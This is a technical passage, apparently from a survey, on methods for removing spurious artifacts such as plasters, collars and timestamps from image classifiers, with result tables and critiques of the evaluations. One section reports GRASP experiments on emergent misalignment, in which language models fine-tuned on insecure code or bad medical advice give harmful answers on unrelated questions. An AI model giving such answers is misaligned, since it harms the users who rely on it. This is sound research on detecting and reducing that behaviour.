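Retraining without the added artifact also doesn't help much. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, tested this on networks that first compute scores for a list of recognisable concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "forest", and then combine the scores into a prediction. Setting a concept's weight to zero removes it from the prediction. Six computer science students marked the concepts they considered spurious, and the researchers compared removal alone, removal followed by ordinary retraining, and removal followed by their method, CBDebug.

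They used two such networks. PIP-Net learns its concepts as image patches, and Post-hoc CBM scores images against a list of words. The data were Waterbirds and MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs in which the animal correlates with being indoors or outdoors. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network and data | Original | Concepts removed | Removed and retrained | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
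| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Removal alone harmed Post-hoc CBM, which uses only 10 to 30 concepts. Enouen and Galhotra suspect the network had relied on the background at the expense of valid concepts, so little was left once the background was removed. PIP-Net, which uses 100 to 200 concepts, fared better.

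Ordinary retraining replaced the removed shortcut concepts with related ones. In Post-hoc CBM, "forest" and "tree" had been among the five strongest concepts for landbirds, and after retraining "bamboo" was among them. For waterbirds, "water" appeared after the students had removed concepts such as "lake". For cats, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". The backgrounds were still correlated with the labels, so any remaining concept that partly described a background still helped predict the label. These lists are better evidence than the accuracies, which varied a lot between debugging sessions. The 13.9% and 51.9% for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds have standard deviations of about 16 points.

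CBDebug changes the training data before retraining. It uses the scores of the removed concepts to estimate how strongly each image follows the unwanted correlation, and gives more weight to images that go against it. For one student's choices on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land received an average weight of 7.1 and the 1,057 on water 0.6, which raises the effective share of waterbirds on land from 5% to 39%. CBDebug also adds pictures of the removed concepts to images that follow the correlation and keeps their labels, much as A-ClArC does. In Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, adding pictures did not help on its own (25.9% worst-group accuracy), whereas reweighting alone reached 55.6%. In PIP-Net, the two methods worked about equally well. Adding the artifact therefore does not always work, at least when only the last layer can adapt, as in Post-hoc CBM.

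### The assumptions behind the projection

Each step in the argument for P-ClArC can fail. The method assumes that the artifact moves activations along $v$, in the same direction for every class, and that valid features have no component along $v$. All clean samples would then have the same position on $v$, so moving any input there would remove the artifact without changing anything else. The later layers would receive the activations of an ordinary clean image and classify it correctly.

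Bareeva and colleagues assume that adding the artifact to an image increases the activations along the concept activation vector (CAV). Projection needs a stronger assumption, because the artifact can also move the activations in other directions. They added artifacts to images and measured the cosine similarity between the CAV and the resulting change in ResNet-18's activations. Pattern CAVs computed from the existing images had a cosine of 0.56 for the green box in FunnyBirds and 0.47 for lamp reflections in ISIC. With generated pairs of images, these rose to 0.82 and 0.62. CAVs taken from the weights of linear classifiers reached at most 0.34. At a cosine of 0.56, projection leaves 83% of the length of the artifact's shift, and whether the remainder matters depends on how the later layers respond to it.

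Projection leaves valid features intact only if they are perpendicular to $v$. Anders and colleagues themselves call it a strong assumption that this holds for all other concepts. A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a network may well represent more concepts than that. Bareeva and colleagues write that the conditions for P-ClArC are rarely met in practice, and they found strong correlations between the CAVs of artifacts and other concepts. Their example is a horse classifier that relies on the hurdles in show-jumping photographs. Hurdles are striped, so suppressing them may also suppress the stripes that distinguish a zebra from a horse. A small overlap does little harm. If a valid feature has a cosine of 0.3 with $v$, projection removes 9% of its effect on a linear classifier whose weights point along that feature, compared with 49% at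 a cosine of 0.7.

Clean samples have a single position on $v$ only if nothing but the artifact varies in that direction. Measuring the spread of $v^\top a$ on clean images tests this. A wide spread can make projection harmful even if $v$ is exactly right and the spread is unrelated to the class. In the earlier example with scatter, the two activations of the clean class A samples each had a variance of 1, and their covariance was −0.75. The classifier adds the activations, so their deviations partly cancel, and if the scatter is normal, it misclassifies 8% of these samples. Fixing the first activation at its mean removes this cancellation, so the score varies as much as the second activation does and the error doubles to 16%.

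A direction estimated in one class may not fit another, as with the shirt collars in Adience. The clean samples of another class may also have a different average position on $v$, but P-ClArC would move them all to the position typical of benign lesions.

For a linear head, the formula for $w'$ determines what happens to a projected point. Anders and colleagues extend it to deeper networks on the grounds that these are piecewise linear, meaning that they act as a different linear function in each region of feature space. But the projection can move a sample into a different region. It can also produce activations that the layer never could. Many layers end with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Projecting (2, 0) along (0.8, 0.6) with the origin as reference gives (0.72, −0.96), and no training image ever gave the next layer a negative value there. A-ClArC's forward map can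 also produce such values, but A-ClArC trains the later layers on them.

### Coloured digits

Anders and colleagues first tested both methods on coloured MNIST, where they could add the artifact to any image. For A-ClArC, they trained the ten small networks from the earlier experiment for ten more passes through the training data, this time with 20% of the images in every class given the artifact's colour. Every network then did nearly as well on a fully coloured test set as on the ordinary one. Accuracy on the ordinary set was about 99% both before and after the retraining.

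This is strong evidence that the retraining works when the artifact model is perfect. The researchers coloured the added images with the same procedure that created the artifact, so the experiment did not test an estimated direction.

The test of P-ClArC did use estimated directions, on a network with the same architecture but less training. The researchers applied the projection at the input or after the first convolutional layer, and coloured none, half or all of the test images. As they coloured more images, the corrected network's advantage over the original grew, but unlike the retrained networks, it still lost some accuracy. The results varied widely between colours.

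As a control, Anders and colleagues replaced the CAV with a random vector. Accuracy dropped far below that of the original network, even on uncoloured images, which they take as confirmation that the CAVs capture the colours meaningfully. The size of the drop is odd, though, because projecting along a random vector should barely change the image. A colour MNIST image consists of 2,352 numbers, and in that many dimensions a random vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with the difference between the image and the reference point. The projection should therefore change the image by only about 2% of that difference.

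A possible explanation is that the random vectors were longer than 1, though the preprint doesn't give their length. The map contains $v$ twice, so a vector of length 10 moves a sample 100 times too far, which would ruin any classifier. If this happened, the control shows the effect of a badly scaled map and is little evidence about the direction. A CAV computed from shuffled artifact labels and scaled to length 1 would be a fairer comparison.

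### Skin lesions and a circular test

For the plasters in ISIC 2019, Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 on nine classes. It reached 82.15% accuracy on a tenth of the data that they had set aside. Plasters occur only in the class "melanocytic nevus", the ordinary mole. The researchers added the CAV to the activations of every image, applied P-ClArC, and recorded the average probabilities that the network gave to the true class and to "nevus":

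| Layer | True class: original | CAV added | Corrected | Nevus: original | CAV added | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

At layer 10, P-ClArC restores the original probabilities almost perfectly. But, as with the sensitivity score $S$, the backward map cancels any amount $c$ added along $v$, whatever $v$ represents:

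$$h^-(a+cv) = a + cv - vv^\top(a+cv-z) = a - vv^\top(a-z) = h^-(a) .$$

The recovery to 0.96 therefore shows only that the projection hardly changes the network's output. At the input layer, for example, adding the CAV lowered the probability of "nevus" to zero, so the CAV can't have represented plasters as the network uses them, yet P-ClArC still raised the true class from 0.38 to 0.83.

Anders and colleagues acknowledge that such a test proves something only if the CAV represents the right concept, so they add two checks: whether adding the CAV makes "nevus" more likely, and heatmaps. In the heatmaps for three photographs with real plasters, the correction at layer 10 reduced the relevance of the plaster and increased that of the mole. At layer 4, the mole often lost relevance too. The heatmaps avoid circularity because the plasters were in the original photographs, but three examples are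 very few.

The way in which the researchers added the CAV complicates matters further. In some of the tests of P-ClArC, they did not simply add it but mixed it with the activations in equal parts. The corrected activations are then

$$h^-\!\left(\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 cv\right) = \tfrac12 (I-vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z ,$$

so the component along $v$ is right but every other component is half its normal size. This alone can make a network less certain. If the logits of two classes differ by 3, the more likely class has a probability of 0.95, and if halving the activations halves the difference, the probability falls to 0.82. Part of the damage that the test attributes to the artifact may therefore come from weakened valid features.

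The probabilities also come from the training data, since the public test set has no labels. Anders and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because P-ClArC involves no further training. However, the network had already seen these images a hundred times, and it gives the true class an average probability of 0.97, far higher than we would expect on new images given an accuracy of 82%. Predictions for new images are probably less certain and easier to change. Anders and colleagues had labels for the tenth of the data they held out, but they report no accuracy on it after the correction.

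### Shirt collars

The Adience experiment does include new images. A VGG-16 that had learned to treat a shirt collar as a sign of a man reached 94.02% accuracy on the held-out fifth of the dataset. Anders and colleagues then used P-ClArC to suppress the collar feature.

Adding the CAV at layer 10 raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. P-ClArC then lowered it to 0.40, below the original value. Anders and colleagues suggest that this overcorrection occurs either because the network relies so heavily on collars that removing them makes a large difference, or because the CAV also contains other features of men that tend to appear with collars.

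They also counted how many predictions changed when they applied P-ClArC to the unaltered test photographs. The next table gives the percentage of wrong predictions that became right and of right predictions that became wrong.

| Layer | Men: wrong to right | Men: right to wrong | Women: wrong to right | Women: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 15.7 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
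| 10 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

The correction reduced overall accuracy. It fixed a larger share of the wrong predictions than it spoiled of the correct ones, but far more predictions were correct to begin with. The preprint doesn't give the new accuracy, but the table allows an estimate. Out of 10,000 photographs, half of men and half of women, a network with 94% accuracy in each group gets 9,400 right. At layer 10, the correction fixes about 34 predictions and spoils about 61, so accuracy falls by roughly 0.3 percentage points. At the input layer, it falls by about 0.6 points.

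The high repair rates don't show that the method found the collar. A network is often unsure about the images it gets wrong, so almost any disturbance will change a larger share of those predictions than of the correct ones. The input layer has the highest repair rates in the table, although its CAV evidently didn't represent collars, since adding it made "male" less likely.

These figures also cast doubt on both explanations of the overcorrection. By the same estimate, P-ClArC at layer 10 changed about 28 predictions from male to female and 67 from female to male. If the researchers had simply added the CAV, the projection would have cancelled it exactly, and the corrected probabilities would match those for the unaltered photographs. It is hard to see how the average probability of "male" could fall by 0.11 while more predictions moved towards "male" than away from it. The half-sized activations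 from the mixing seem a more likely cause.

The individual cases are mixed as well. P-ClArC corrected the prediction for one woman by suppressing her pearl necklace, which the network had treated as a collar. In another photograph, the CAV responded to the shape of a woman's long hair. Many of the other changed predictions for women were for faces that the network had already classified with low confidence, such as those of small children.

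The correction was meant to make predictions fairer to women who wear collars. At layer 10, it turned correct predictions into wrong ones about twice as often for women as for men. Anders and colleagues don't report results separately for women with collars, so accuracy may have improved for them while falling for others, or it may have fallen for them too.

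## Restricting the correction to what needs it

P-ClArC applies its projection to every input, including those without the artifact. In 2024, Bareeva and colleagues used it on ISIC 2019 to suppress plasters, pen marks and lamp reflections together. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 83.3% to 61.0% for a ResNet-18, from 79.5% to 63.8% for a VGG-16 and from 85.3% to 51.5% for an EfficientNet-B0, whose F1 score fell to 8.5%. After the projection, EfficientNet-B0 apparently gave every lesion the same label. A network that labelled every lesion an ordinary mole would get that F1 score, averaged over eight classes, if moles made up 51.5% of the photographs.

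Part of this harm comes from errors in the CAV and from valid features that overlap with it. But even a perfect CAV can do harm, because a feature can be spurious for one class and valid for another. In the horse classifier that relies on striped hurdles, suppose one activation, $a_1$, responds to stripes and another, $a_2$, responds to the body shape that horses and zebras share. The horse logit is $a_1+a_2$ and the zebra logit is $3a_1-2$.

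| Picture | Activations | Horse logit | Zebra logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in a field | (0, 1) | 1 | −2 |
| Horse behind a hurdle | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Zebra | (2, 1) | 3 | 4 |

The network classifies all three correctly. P-ClArC would set $a_1$ to 0, its value for horses without hurdles. The zebra's logits would then be 1 and −2, and the network would classify it as a horse. Stripes should stop affecting the horse logit but keep affecting the zebra logit.

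### Penalising sensitivity to the artifact

Right-reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) can make this distinction. *From Hope to Safety*, a 2023 preprint published at the AAAI conference in 2024, introduced it as a way of fine-tuning the network with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a\,[\,m^\top f(a)\,]\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, and $f(a)$ is the vector of logits that the upper layers compute from the activations $a$. The vector $m$ contains one weight per class, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The product of the gradient and the CAV $v$ is the rate at which the weighted sum of logits changes as the activations move in the artifact's direction. Squaring this rate penalises increases and decreases alike. As in A-ClArC, the layers up to the CAV stay fixed.

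If the upper layers are linear, with a score of $w^\top a + b$, the score's gradient with respect to $a$ is $w$ for every input, and the penalty is $\lambda(w^\top v)^2$. The penalty's gradient with respect to $w$ is $2\lambda(w^\top v)\,v$, so the penalty alone moves $w$ only along $v$, until the two are perpendicular. This gives $(I-vv^\top)w$, the same weights that projection produces. The two methods differ because RR-ClArC also keeps minimising the cross-entropy.

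One training step on the original data changed the weights of the (1, 1) classifier to (1.03, 1.20). With a penalty of $\lambda=0.25$, the same step gives (0.53, 1.20). RR-ClArC doesn't need the class B samples with the artifact that A-ClArC has to create. Projection reduces weights of (1, 0) to (0, 0), but one step of RR-ClArC changes them to (0.58, 0.37), so the classifier starts to use the valid feature. RR-ClArC also needs no reference point $z$, since training adjusts the constant $b$.

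RR-ClArC removes the artifact's influence only approximately. The artifact still predicts the label in the training data, so the cross-entropy loss pushes its weight up while the penalty pushes it down. With the second weight held at 1, the artifact's weight settles at about 0.25 for $\lambda=0.25$ and at about 0.03 for $\lambda=2.5$.

The class weights $m$ restrict the correction to particular logits. With a weight of 1 for "horse" and 0 for "zebra", the penalty removes the effect of stripes on the horse logit but not on the zebra logit. The horse logit is then 1 for all three pictures, and the classifier still classifies them all correctly.

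To correct every class, one could set all the weights to 1, but then opposite effects cancel. If an artifact raises one logit by 1 and lowers another by 1, the sum doesn't change and the penalty is zero. *From Hope to Safety* therefore gives each class a weight of 1 or −1 at random for each sample. If $g_c$ is the sensitivity of logit $c$ to the artifact, the average penalty is then

$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\Big(\sum_c m_c\, g_c\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_c g_c^2 ,$$

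which is zero only if no logit responds. In the example it is 2.

### Accuracy and relevance after RR-ClArC

*From Hope to Safety* compares the methods on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. In three of the four datasets, the researchers added the artifact to one class. They brightened 20% of the hand radiographs in one age group and put a timestamp on half of ImageNet's pictures of tench, a kind of fish. In ISIC 2019, they hid a barely visible text message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of 8% to 12.5% of the melanoma images. The fourth dataset, CelebA, already contained an artifact. People with shirt collars in CelebA are rarely blond, and the networks had learned to treat a collar as evidence against blond hair.

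All the ClArC methods used pattern CAVs from the last convolutional layer, and the researchers fine-tuned every network for ten passes through the data. Every image in the poisoned test sets contained the artifact. For CelebA, these were the test photographs that show a collar. The table gives the accuracy of VGG-16 on clean and poisoned images, in per cent.

| Method | Radiographs, brightness | ISIC, hidden message | ImageNet, timestamp | CelebA, collar |
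|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

Across all twelve combinations of network and dataset, RR-ClArC raised accuracy on poisoned images by 10 to 28 percentage points. On VGG-16, P-ClArC did equally well against the timestamp and almost as well against the brightness, without fine-tuning for the correction. But RR-ClArC never failed badly, whereas P-ClArC reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 56.6% on clean CelebA images and EfficientNet-B0's to 19.7% on clean ISIC images.

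RR-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean data by less than 2 points on VGG-16, but by 5.5 points for ISIC and 4.6 for CelebA on EfficientNet-B0. *From Hope to Safety* attributes such losses to valid concepts that overlap with the artifact's direction. Strengthening the penalty raised accuracy on poisoned images at first, but eventually made the network worse at everything. Anyone choosing the penalty strength $\lambda$ needs some validation images that show the artifact in other classes, because accuracy on clean data gives no reason to increase it.

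For the two artifacts that cover a definite area, the researchers also measured the artifact's share of the relevance. In VGG-16, the timestamp's share fell from 19.6% to 8.7% with RR-ClArC, 12.2% with A-ClArC and 15.9% with P-ClArC. The collar's share fell from 13.6% to 2.3%.

In EfficientNet-B0, the collar's share fell only from 26.1% to 21.3%, although the network's sensitivity along the CAV dropped to nearly zero. The network presumably still used collars through other directions, which a penalty on a single CAV can't affect.

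To test the class weights, the researchers looked for ImageNet classes where adding a timestamp to an image raises the class's logit. For VGG-16 these included "digital clock", "scoreboard" and "web site", where printed characters are a valid feature. A-ClArC and P-ClArC lowered the accuracy for these classes. RR-ClArC lowered it by a similar amount when penalising all logits, but not when penalising only the "tench" logit. On ResNet-18, P-ClArC surprisingly improved accuracy for the related classes. Its backward map gives every image the average component along $v$, so it adds some of the timestamp direction to images that have less than average.

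### Penalties on pixel heatmaps

Earlier methods penalised explanations at the level of pixels. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which Andrew Ross and colleagues published in 2017, uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For each training image, someone supplies a mask $M$ that is 1 on the pixels the network should ignore and 0 elsewhere, and the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i \Big(M_i\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_c \log p_c\Big)^2 ,$$

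where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), the method that Rieger and colleagues used against the plasters, also needs to know which pixels to ignore. It replaces the gradient with a score that separates the contribution of those pixels from that of the rest of the image.

A mask takes more work to make than a yes-or-no artifact label, and for some artifacts no useful mask exists. A change in brightness affects every pixel, so the mask covers the whole image and the penalty discourages the network from using any of it. In *From Hope to Safety*, RRR left VGG-16's accuracy on brightened radiographs at 49.8%. It did much better against collars, raising accuracy from 82.8% to 91.2%. RRR took up to 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning on EfficientNet-B0, whereas RR-ClArC added about 20% to the fine-tuning time on VGG-16.

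A more basic objection to any penalty on explanations is that fine-tuning could make a heatmap look right while the network still relies on the artifact, because a network's heatmaps can change while its predictions stay the same. The combined loss even encourages this, since using the artifact lowers the cross-entropy and keeping it out of the heatmap lowers the penalty.

The results for RRR suggest the concern is realistic. On VGG-16, RRR reduced the timestamp's share of the relevance to 6.8%, the lowest share of any method, but accuracy on poisoned images rose only from 43.5% to 49.6%. P-ClArC left the share at 15.9% but reached 62.6% accuracy on these images.

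RR-ClArC is less exposed to the objection because it penalises the output's actual rate of change. With a linear head, $w^\top v=0$ means that no movement along $v$ can change the score. For a deeper head,

$$f(a+cv)-f(a) = \int_0^c \nabla f(a+tv)\cdot v\; dt ,$$

so the output can't change if the gradient along $v$ is zero all the way from the clean activations to those with the artifact. But fine-tuning only checks the gradient at the training samples. If these have a component along $v$ of either 0 or 2, a head could be flat around both values and rise steeply in between. The penalty would be zero, and the artifact would still change the output.

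A low penalty or a clean heatmap is not enough to show that a correction worked. Accuracy on poisoned images is better evidence because it depends on the predictions themselves. RR-ClArC raised it by 10 to 28 points, so the correction changed more than the explanations.

### Correcting only some inputs

Bareeva and colleagues propose Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), which keeps the projection but applies it only when an input meets a condition. The network first processes the input as usual. A function $r(x)$ then returns the set of artifacts to suppress. If the set is empty, the original prediction stands. Otherwise, the joint formula for several artifacts removes the chosen directions from the activations, and the upper layers run again on the result.

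The simplest condition is the predicted class. In the horse example, R-ClArC would suppress stripes only after a prediction of "horse", so a picture that the network classifies as a zebra stays as it is. The condition can also be the presence of the artifact, which a linear SVM detects from the activations. Bareeva and colleagues tested both conditions separately and in combination. They also suggest, but did not test, finer conditions, such as requiring that the artifact was relevant to the prediction or having an expert decide from the heatmap.

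The first tests used a ten-class version of FunnyBirds in which half the training images of one class contained between one and ten unusual background objects. Suppressing all ten objects with P-ClArC reduced VGG-16's accuracy on clean images from 91.8% to 4.6%. With R-ClArC, accuracy was 91.8% under the class condition and 87.6% under the artifact condition. On ResNet-18, P-ClArC reduced accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%, while R-ClArC kept it at 92.6% or higher.

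These figures show that R-ClArC avoids damage, but not that it corrects errors. The background objects appeared only in the class they predict, so relying on them never led to a wrong answer in this test.

Another version with two classes did test the correction of errors. Bareeva and colleagues put a green box into a third of the training images of the first class and labelled those images as the second. The uncorrected ResNet-18 classified 98.8% of clean birds correctly but only 12.1% of the birds with a box. The results for all three networks, in per cent, were:

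| Network | Test images | Original | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class | R-ClArC, artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 98.8 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 97.6 |
| ResNet-18 | With box | 12.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| VGG-16 | Clean | 98.8 | 59.9 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| VGG-16 | With box | 27.3 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 3.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | With box | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

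The F1 scores suggest that the artifact condition repairs ResNet-18 less fully than it seems to. After P-ClArC, ResNet-18 had an F1 score of 28.6% on clean images, which is what a network with 40.1% accuracy gets if it assigns every bird to the first class. The test birds with a box evidently all belong to that class, so this answer is right for them. With R-ClArC, the network gives this answer only when a box is detected, which keeps the clean accuracy high, but it would probably still mislabel a bird of the second class with a box.

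On VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the projection didn't correct the effect of the box, and no condition on when to apply it could change that. R-ClArC improved on P-ClArC for these models mainly by applying the projection to fewer inputs.

The ISIC 2019 experiment used real artifacts. Bareeva and colleagues linked plasters to ordinary moles, reflections to benign keratoses (another harmless kind of lesion) and pen marks to both. They tested the networks on clean photographs and on a poisoned set in which they had pasted a reflection onto every image. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

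| Network | Test images | Original | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class | R-ClArC, artifact | R-ClArC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Poisoned | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16 | Clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG-16 | Poisoned | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
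| EfficientNet-B0 | Poisoned | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

R-ClArC prevented most of the damage to clean images. On poisoned images, the class condition improved all three networks by 8 to 28 points. Bareeva and colleagues write that R-ClArC consistently beat the original networks on these images, but ResNet-18 scored lower than the original with the artifact condition (46.2% against 50.1%) and barely improved with both conditions.

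### When the trigger is wrong

A trigger can fire on a clean image or miss an artifact. If it fires on a share $q$ of the clean images at random, accuracy on them becomes

$$(1-q)\,C + q\,C' ,$$

where $C$ is the original network's accuracy and $C'$ is the accuracy with the projection always on. For VGG-16 on ISIC, with $C=79.5$ and $C'=63.8$, a false-alarm rate of 5% costs only 0.8 percentage points.

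Missed artifacts are a bigger problem. Always applying the projection raised VGG-16's accuracy on poisoned images by 36.7 points, but applying it only when the detector found an artifact raised accuracy by just 7.5. Bareeva and colleagues attribute the difference to cases where the detector failed to trigger the correction. The detector had classified 93% of held-out samples correctly, but its training images had real reflections and the test images had pasted ones. A detector in a clinic could similarly miss reflections from a new kind of lamp.

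The class condition needs no detector because the predicted class triggers the correction. If a reflection makes the network mistake a melanoma for a keratosis, the prediction "keratosis" triggers the projection. Correct predictions of that class trigger it too, which explains some of EfficientNet-B0's loss on clean images. Requiring both conditions reduces false alarms but increases misses. For a melanoma with a plaster, a miss leaves the dangerous error uncorrected, so a sensitive trigger seems worth some false alarms.

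Even a perfect trigger leaves one kind of error uncorrected. A network that has learned to associate plasters with benign lesions may classify a benign lesion as malignant because the image has no plaster. Neither condition for the correction is then met, since there is no artifact to detect and the predicted class is not the one associated with plasters. RR-ClArC could correct this error because it retrains the upper layers to give more weight to the lesion.

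Bareeva and colleagues also acknowledge that R-ClArC doesn't improve the projection itself. Even when the trigger fires correctly, the projection may still remove valid features from that image or fail to remove all of the artifact.

### Removing the association from the fine-tuning updates

Some features are useful to a network until fine-tuning associates them with the wrong thing. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that a correction should then remove the new association and keep the feature. Their method, GRASP, prevents fine-tuning from increasing the network's reliance on the feature. They tested it only on language models.

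GRASP works with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of fine-tuning in which each weight matrix $W$ stays fixed and training learns a small update $\Delta W$ to add to it. The method first fine-tunes the model normally. For each $\Delta W$, it finds the unit vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$ (the top singular vectors) for which $u_1^\top \Delta W\, v_1$ is largest. These describe the strongest single change that the fine-tuning made, from an input direction $v_1$ to an output direction $u_1$. GRASP then discards the update and fine-tunes again from the start, removing this component from every gradient $G$:

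$$G \leftarrow G - (u_1^\top G\, v_1)\,u_1 v_1^\top .$$

If $u_1=v_1=(1,0)$ and $G=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$, the corrected gradient is $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$. This correction leaves the existing $u_1v_1^\top$ component of $W$ unchanged, whereas projecting the activations would remove it.

The main test was on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. After ordinary fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter coding model, 4.0% of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. GRASP reduced this to 0.0%, while the score on the coding task fell from 93.9% to 92.3%. An earlier method, which removes labelled directions from the activations during fine-tuning, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5% but scored 84.8% on the task.

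In a smaller model trained to give bad medical advice, GRASP reduced the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. Suppressing the direction in the model's activations after training reduced the share to 0.3%, but the model then refused 65 of 800 questions and followed its medical training much less closely.

GRASP needs no artifact labels because it assumes that the spurious feature causes the strongest change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that $u_1$ and $v_1$ approximate the spurious directions if the spurious part of the gradient is large and consistent and the real task spreads over many directions. With enough data, their lower bound on the agreement is

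$$1 - \frac{2\,\|\mu_T\|}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r}} ,$$

where $\|\mu_T\|$ is the size of the average task gradient, $r$ the number of directions it spreads over and $\bar\alpha$ the size of the spurious part. If the spurious part is ten times as large as the task part and $r=4$, the bound is 0.9. If the two are equally large, it is 0 and guarantees nothing.

This assumption may fail for an artifact like the plasters. Every example in the insecure-code data came from the same kind of malicious author, but only about half of the benign lesions have a plaster. Telling benign from malignant may also be a simple task that changes the network mainly in one direction. GRASP would then remove the change produced by learning the task and leave the one produced by the plasters. Labels could help choose a better direction to block. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried this with the coding model, taking the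 direction from answers that a judge had labelled as misaligned or aligned. With this direction, 0.6% of answers were misaligned after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two, compared with 0.0% for GRASP after two. Labels gave no advantage there, but they may help more with plasters, where the strongest change is less likely to come from the artifact.

### Specifying the valid features

One can also name the features the network should use, instead of an artifact to ignore. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) do this for vision transformers in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, and generate the masks automatically. A language model lists concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and a segmentation model marks where they appear in each picture. The marked areas are combined into a mask $S$.

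The method computes a heatmap with values $\Phi_p$ between 0 and 1, using a version of LRP for transformers, and adds two penalties:

$$-\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log \Phi_p \;-\; \frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\notin S}\log(1-\Phi_p) ,$$

where $\bar S$ is the area outside the mask. The first raises relevance on the concepts, and the second lowers it elsewhere. A third term in the loss trains the network towards the class that it already predicts, to keep its accuracy from collapsing.

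Fine-tuning used 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. In a comparison of different masks, the accuracy of a ViT-B rose from 16.1% to 26.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong, and from 35.1% to 42.3% on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints. Averaged over four networks, the gains on both sets were about as large for classes left out of fine-tuning as for those included, so the networks had not simply memorised where to look for particular objects.

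Elisha and colleagues conclude that concept masks work better than outlines of the whole object. On ImageNet-A, concept masks scored 1.9 points higher than the outlines, which gave 24.1%. That difference is smaller than the variation between their experiments, in which ViT-B with concept masks scored from 24.1% to 27.8% on the same set. The evidence for suppressing the background is stronger. In one experiment, leaving out the background penalty lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1%, while leaving out the concept penalty did not change it.

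The objection about manipulated explanations seems especially relevant to this loss, which changes the heatmap while training the network to keep its predictions. The higher accuracy on unfamiliar photographs shows that fine-tuning also changed how the network classifies images. But the experiments didn't add an artifact to the test images, so they don't show whether a particular artifact has lost its influence.

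The method also relies on the language model to identify valid features. Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow context outside the object, such as water as evidence for a duck. In Waterbirds, water is the artifact, so a mask that included it would reinforce the shortcut.

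## What removal does to accuracy and how to measure it

Removing an artifact can lower a classifier's test accuracy even if the correction works perfectly, because the artifact helps wherever it still accompanies the class. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so the same plasters appear beside the same kind of lesion. A classifier that stops using the plasters loses evidence that pointed to the right answer in most of these images.

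Suppose a test set has 1,000 skin lesions and, unlike ISIC, includes a few malignant ones with a plaster. The next table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for a classifier before correction and after two different corrections.

| Group | Images | Original | Good correction | Harmful correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, plaster | 400 | 99 | 84 | 75 |
| Benign, no plaster | 400 | 80 | 82 | 70 |
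| Malignant, no plaster | 190 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Malignant, plaster | 10 | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Overall accuracy | 1,000 | 86.9 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| Average-group accuracy | | 67.3 | 79.0 | 66.3 |
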